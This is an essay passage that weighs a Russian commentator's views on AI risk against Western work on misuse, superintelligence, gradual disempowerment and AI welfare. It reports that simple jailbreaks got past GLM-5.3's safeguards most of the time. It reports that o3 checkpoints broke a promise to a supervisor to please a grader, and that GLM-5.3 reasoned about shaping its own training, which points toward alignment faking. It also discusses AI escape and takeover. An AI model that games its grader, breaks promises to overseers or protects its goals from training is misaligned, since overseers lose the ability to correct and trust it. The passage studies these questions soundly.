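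A defender could reply that misuse is more urgent. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The study comes from Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and reports that the same attacks failed against its own safeguarded models, so it has an interest in the result. In Govorit Moskva's *Билл Гейтс заявил о вероятности гибели одного млрд человек из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian radio station's report of an NBC interview, Bill Gates likewise calls ill-intentioned people with the newest AI tools the most powerful weapon there has ever been. This is a good reason to act on misuse now, but it doesn't reduce the other danger.

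Another reply is that a superintelligence might care slightly about people rather than be indifferent to them, because developers train models on human writing and reward them for being helpful. Slight concern could be enough for it to spare humanity if doing so took very few of its resources, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2023 exchange with Soares.

The defender could also question the scale of the heat example. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts from the sun. Energy use would have to grow about a thousandfold before the waste heat did what Yudkowsky describes, and people would notice long before that. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence would first make sure nobody could stop it. The two sides would then disagree about how much a machine could do before society reacted.

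### Yampolskiy's permanent ban

Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence and considers a pause too weak. Speaking on The Great Simplification in September 2026, he was happy to keep narrow tools, even superhuman ones, for work such as curing specific diseases. He draws the line there because people can test a narrow tool. For example, a tester can check that a flight-scheduling program never books a departure after the date the passenger needs to arrive. Nobody can list the checks needed for a system that invents new physics. He also thinks a sufficiently advanced system might escape while people were still testing it.

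Kuznetsov has also said that nobody has ever managed to create a safe human, since employees steal data and spouses cheat. But people have roughly equal powers, so a group can restrain one of its members. He expects this to fail against something far more intelligent than all of them. This answers the objection that the danger is people, not AI, better than warnings about robots turning evil do, because our long experience of living with dangerous people depends on none of them being too powerful for the rest.

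Kuznetsov objects to international control because people can run a trained network almost anywhere. This supports Yampolskiy's case for the ban, since a dangerous model that nobody can recall has to be stopped before anyone trains it. The weak point in Yampolskiy's argument is his claim that not building something is "very easy". He says that each laboratory expects its rivals to replace it if it stops alone, so he wants the United States and China to put pressure on all of them at once, which would be very hard to arrange.

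### Can training produce the wrong goals?

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on training going wrong without anyone intending it. Experiments can test a modest version of this claim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developers hope the model learns to do what they want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

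To solve this, the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and company leaders who prefer another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents showed an AI acting on them. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader likes, the model is following the grader. The preferences had to conflict because, in early trials with only one authority, the models tended to assume that the others would agree with it.

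They measured the result as a difference in log-odds, logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R/(1 − R)). R₁ is the share of answers in a certain style when the grader wants that style and the leaders don't, and R₂ is the share when the preferences are reversed. A positive difference means that the model's answers follow the grader's preference over the leaders'.

They applied this to four saved stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, a run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early stages to the late ones. When the documents set users against company leaders, with no grader involved, the gap changed much less.

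Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. On the logarithmic scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty therefore roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 later.

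In the 87% case, the model broke its word even though the documents described OpenAI's leaders as demanding honesty and no user had a bad purpose. Kuznetsov's sentence is hard to apply to this case unless "people" includes whoever designed the grader.

The experiment has limits, most of which Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. The o3 results come from one run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short and simple. The extra training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. In one check of the method, a model deliberately trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, which the researchers attribute to weak training. Wanting a good mark is also very different from being indifferent to human survival. The study supports the first step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, that AI may not end up with the aims its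 developers intended, but it doesn't test the later steps.

A second finding concerns GLM-5.3, the model that Fasano and colleagues found easy to misuse. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models. For example, it considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading transcripts of ordinary tests for the safety laboratory Apollo Research. Nobody had tried to elicit the reasoning, and it appeared in tests that didn't mention training.

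The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared, so these examples look benign. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals and pursue them afterwards. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. The transcripts contain only what the model wrote, which often doesn't match what a model goes on to do. Højmark and Newman didn't find this kind of deception, but they did find an ability it would require.

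### Fast machines and slow institutions

Kuznetsov's timescale of 10 to 15 years is much longer than that of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI systems take over more and more of the research at one leading laboratory during 2027. Each generation helps build the next, and a superintelligence exists by about the end of that year.

The *AI 2027* scenario and Kuznetsov's forecast can both be true. The scenario is about what the best systems can do, while Kuznetsov predicts when society will have settled into a new order. If both are right, superintelligence will arrive about 9 to 14 years before that order does.

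The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much closer to Kuznetsov. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI can't transform the economy quickly because people and organisations can change only so fast. They expect the transformation to take decades, longer than Kuznetsov estimates, and they don't expect a sudden leap to an uncontrollable superintelligence. They also argue that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how useful a model is in real work, since a model that passes a bar exam can't necessarily do a lawyer's job.

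Kuznetsov argues from the wheel, farming and the internet, and a critic can always say that AI is different. Narayanan and Kapoor use historical comparisons too, but they also point to something about AI itself that might hold it back, the gap between its test scores and its performance in real work. Researchers can measure whether that gap is closing. Narayanan and Kapoor also give more advice than Kuznetsov does. They would rather governments made society more resilient to accidents and misuse than restricted who may have the technology.

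Slow adoption protects people only from dangers that arrive through adoption. A hospital has to approve a diagnostic system, buy it and retrain its doctors, which leaves time to notice mistakes. But the AI Futures Project is worried about research inside a few companies that are very keen to use their own models. If a laboratory's AI improved its successor for six months and the successor escaped, it wouldn't matter that most hospitals were still using last year's software. Kuznetsov's point about slow institutions is therefore a decent answer to Vinge's claim about very rapid change in society, but a poor answer to Yudkowsky and Soares.

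### Losing influence without a takeover

His interest in institutions brings him closer to another Western argument. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. They argue that economies and states have served people partly because they needed human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to replace people, and any that refuses will fall behind. People then lose the bargaining power they would need to change course.

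Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending. A general strike would ruin it, so it has to listen to them. Thirty years later, perhaps without anyone planning it, the government gets 90% of its revenue from a handful of AI companies. Citizens can still vote, but a quarrel with the companies would now ruin the government, while it could easily survive a strike.

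Kuznetsov's 2016 essay contains part of the idea. In it, national governments lose power, and most of humanity ends up serving a small, rich group. But this power passes from some people to others, and most people keep some importance because the rich still need their labour. Kuznetsov didn't consider that an AI able to run the factories would take away much of that importance.

The remedies also conflict. In September Kuznetsov worried that safety rules might protect the market leaders from small developers. The natural remedy is more competition, but Kulveit and colleagues see competition as part of what displaces people. A thousand small AI firms might weaken the market leaders and still replace office workers as fast as three large firms would, perhaps faster.

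Kuznetsov's picture of a society that spends years building new institutions around a technology also assumes that people still have enough influence to build them. They did after the spread of farming and the internet, because nobody could run a farm or a website without them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people's influence would be shrinking during the years when Kuznetsov expects them to rebuild.

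### When would a machine's interests count?

There is a serious English-language literature on the subject raised by Kuznetsov's comparison with slavery. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility of some AI systems having moral status in the near future. They consider two routes to moral status, consciousness and robust agency. Robust agency roughly means pursuing goals through something like beliefs, desires and reflection. They don't claim that any existing system has either.

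Kuznetsov's four conditions (memory, goals of its own, awareness of its situation and the ability to make decisions) are mostly about agency. Only the awareness condition might involve consciousness, and he doesn't say whether it does. A system could keep records, pursue goals and describe its position accurately without feeling anything, and some philosophers think such a system would have no interests to harm.

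They also differ about timing. Kuznetsov imagines people of the twenty-second century looking back at us with embarrassment. Long, Sebo and colleagues think companies should start now by acknowledging the issue, assessing their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and preparing policies. Their argument doesn't require certainty. If there is even a modest chance that a system can suffer, and a company is about to run a million copies of it, spending some money to find out seems reasonable. They also warn that caring for machines that feel nothing could take resources away from people and animals.

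In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models had welfare to protect. That month Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* that developers should avoid making systems that seem conscious. Kuznetsov, by contrast, expects people to redraw the line between tool and subject once machines have changed.

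Later work has also taken up a possible conflict that Kuznetsov skips, between controlling AI systems and treating them well. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Long, Sebo and Toni Sims point out that safety researchers confine AI systems, deceive them in tests, monitor them and alter their goals. Such treatment might wrong a being with moral status. Kuznetsov treats control and rights as questions for different periods, but the GLM-5.3 transcripts suggest that they could arise at the same time. If a model tries to protect its goals from training, people have some reason to ask whether it has goals of its own and a strong reason to keep control of it.

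### The same argument inside Russia

Russian and Western views on AI risk overlap. Some Russians sound rather like Kuznetsov. In Govorit Moskva's *Герман Клименко* (2026), German Klimenko, a former presidential adviser on the internet, says that humanity is much more likely to burn in a nuclear war than to die because of AI, though he doesn't rule out the latter. The futurist Alexander Kononov, quoted in RT's *Футуролог Кононов* (2026), wants people to look for ways to make AI safer instead of holding it back. But a Russian commentator could just as easily voice Gates's worries about people with bad intentions.

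Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher, has written about human extinction since at least 2008. He and the American engineer David Denkenberger published *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which lists several dozen ways AI could cause a global catastrophe. They argue that the main dangers change with an AI's level of power. Some could arise before an AI starts to improve itself, others while it is escaping from confinement, and others after it has taken over. If they are right, Kuznetsov could be correct about today's systems and still have missed the danger from later ones.

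Sergey Kuznetsov, an HSE computer scientist with the same surname, comes closer to the Western arguments than Evgeny does. RT reported in October 2026 that he had mentioned known cases of neural networks acting in ways their developers did not expect, and the risk of someone turning autonomous AI against particular groups of people. He shares Evgeny's doubts about international control, but for a different reason: an inspector would find it hard to tell what a computing system is for without access to its internal processes.
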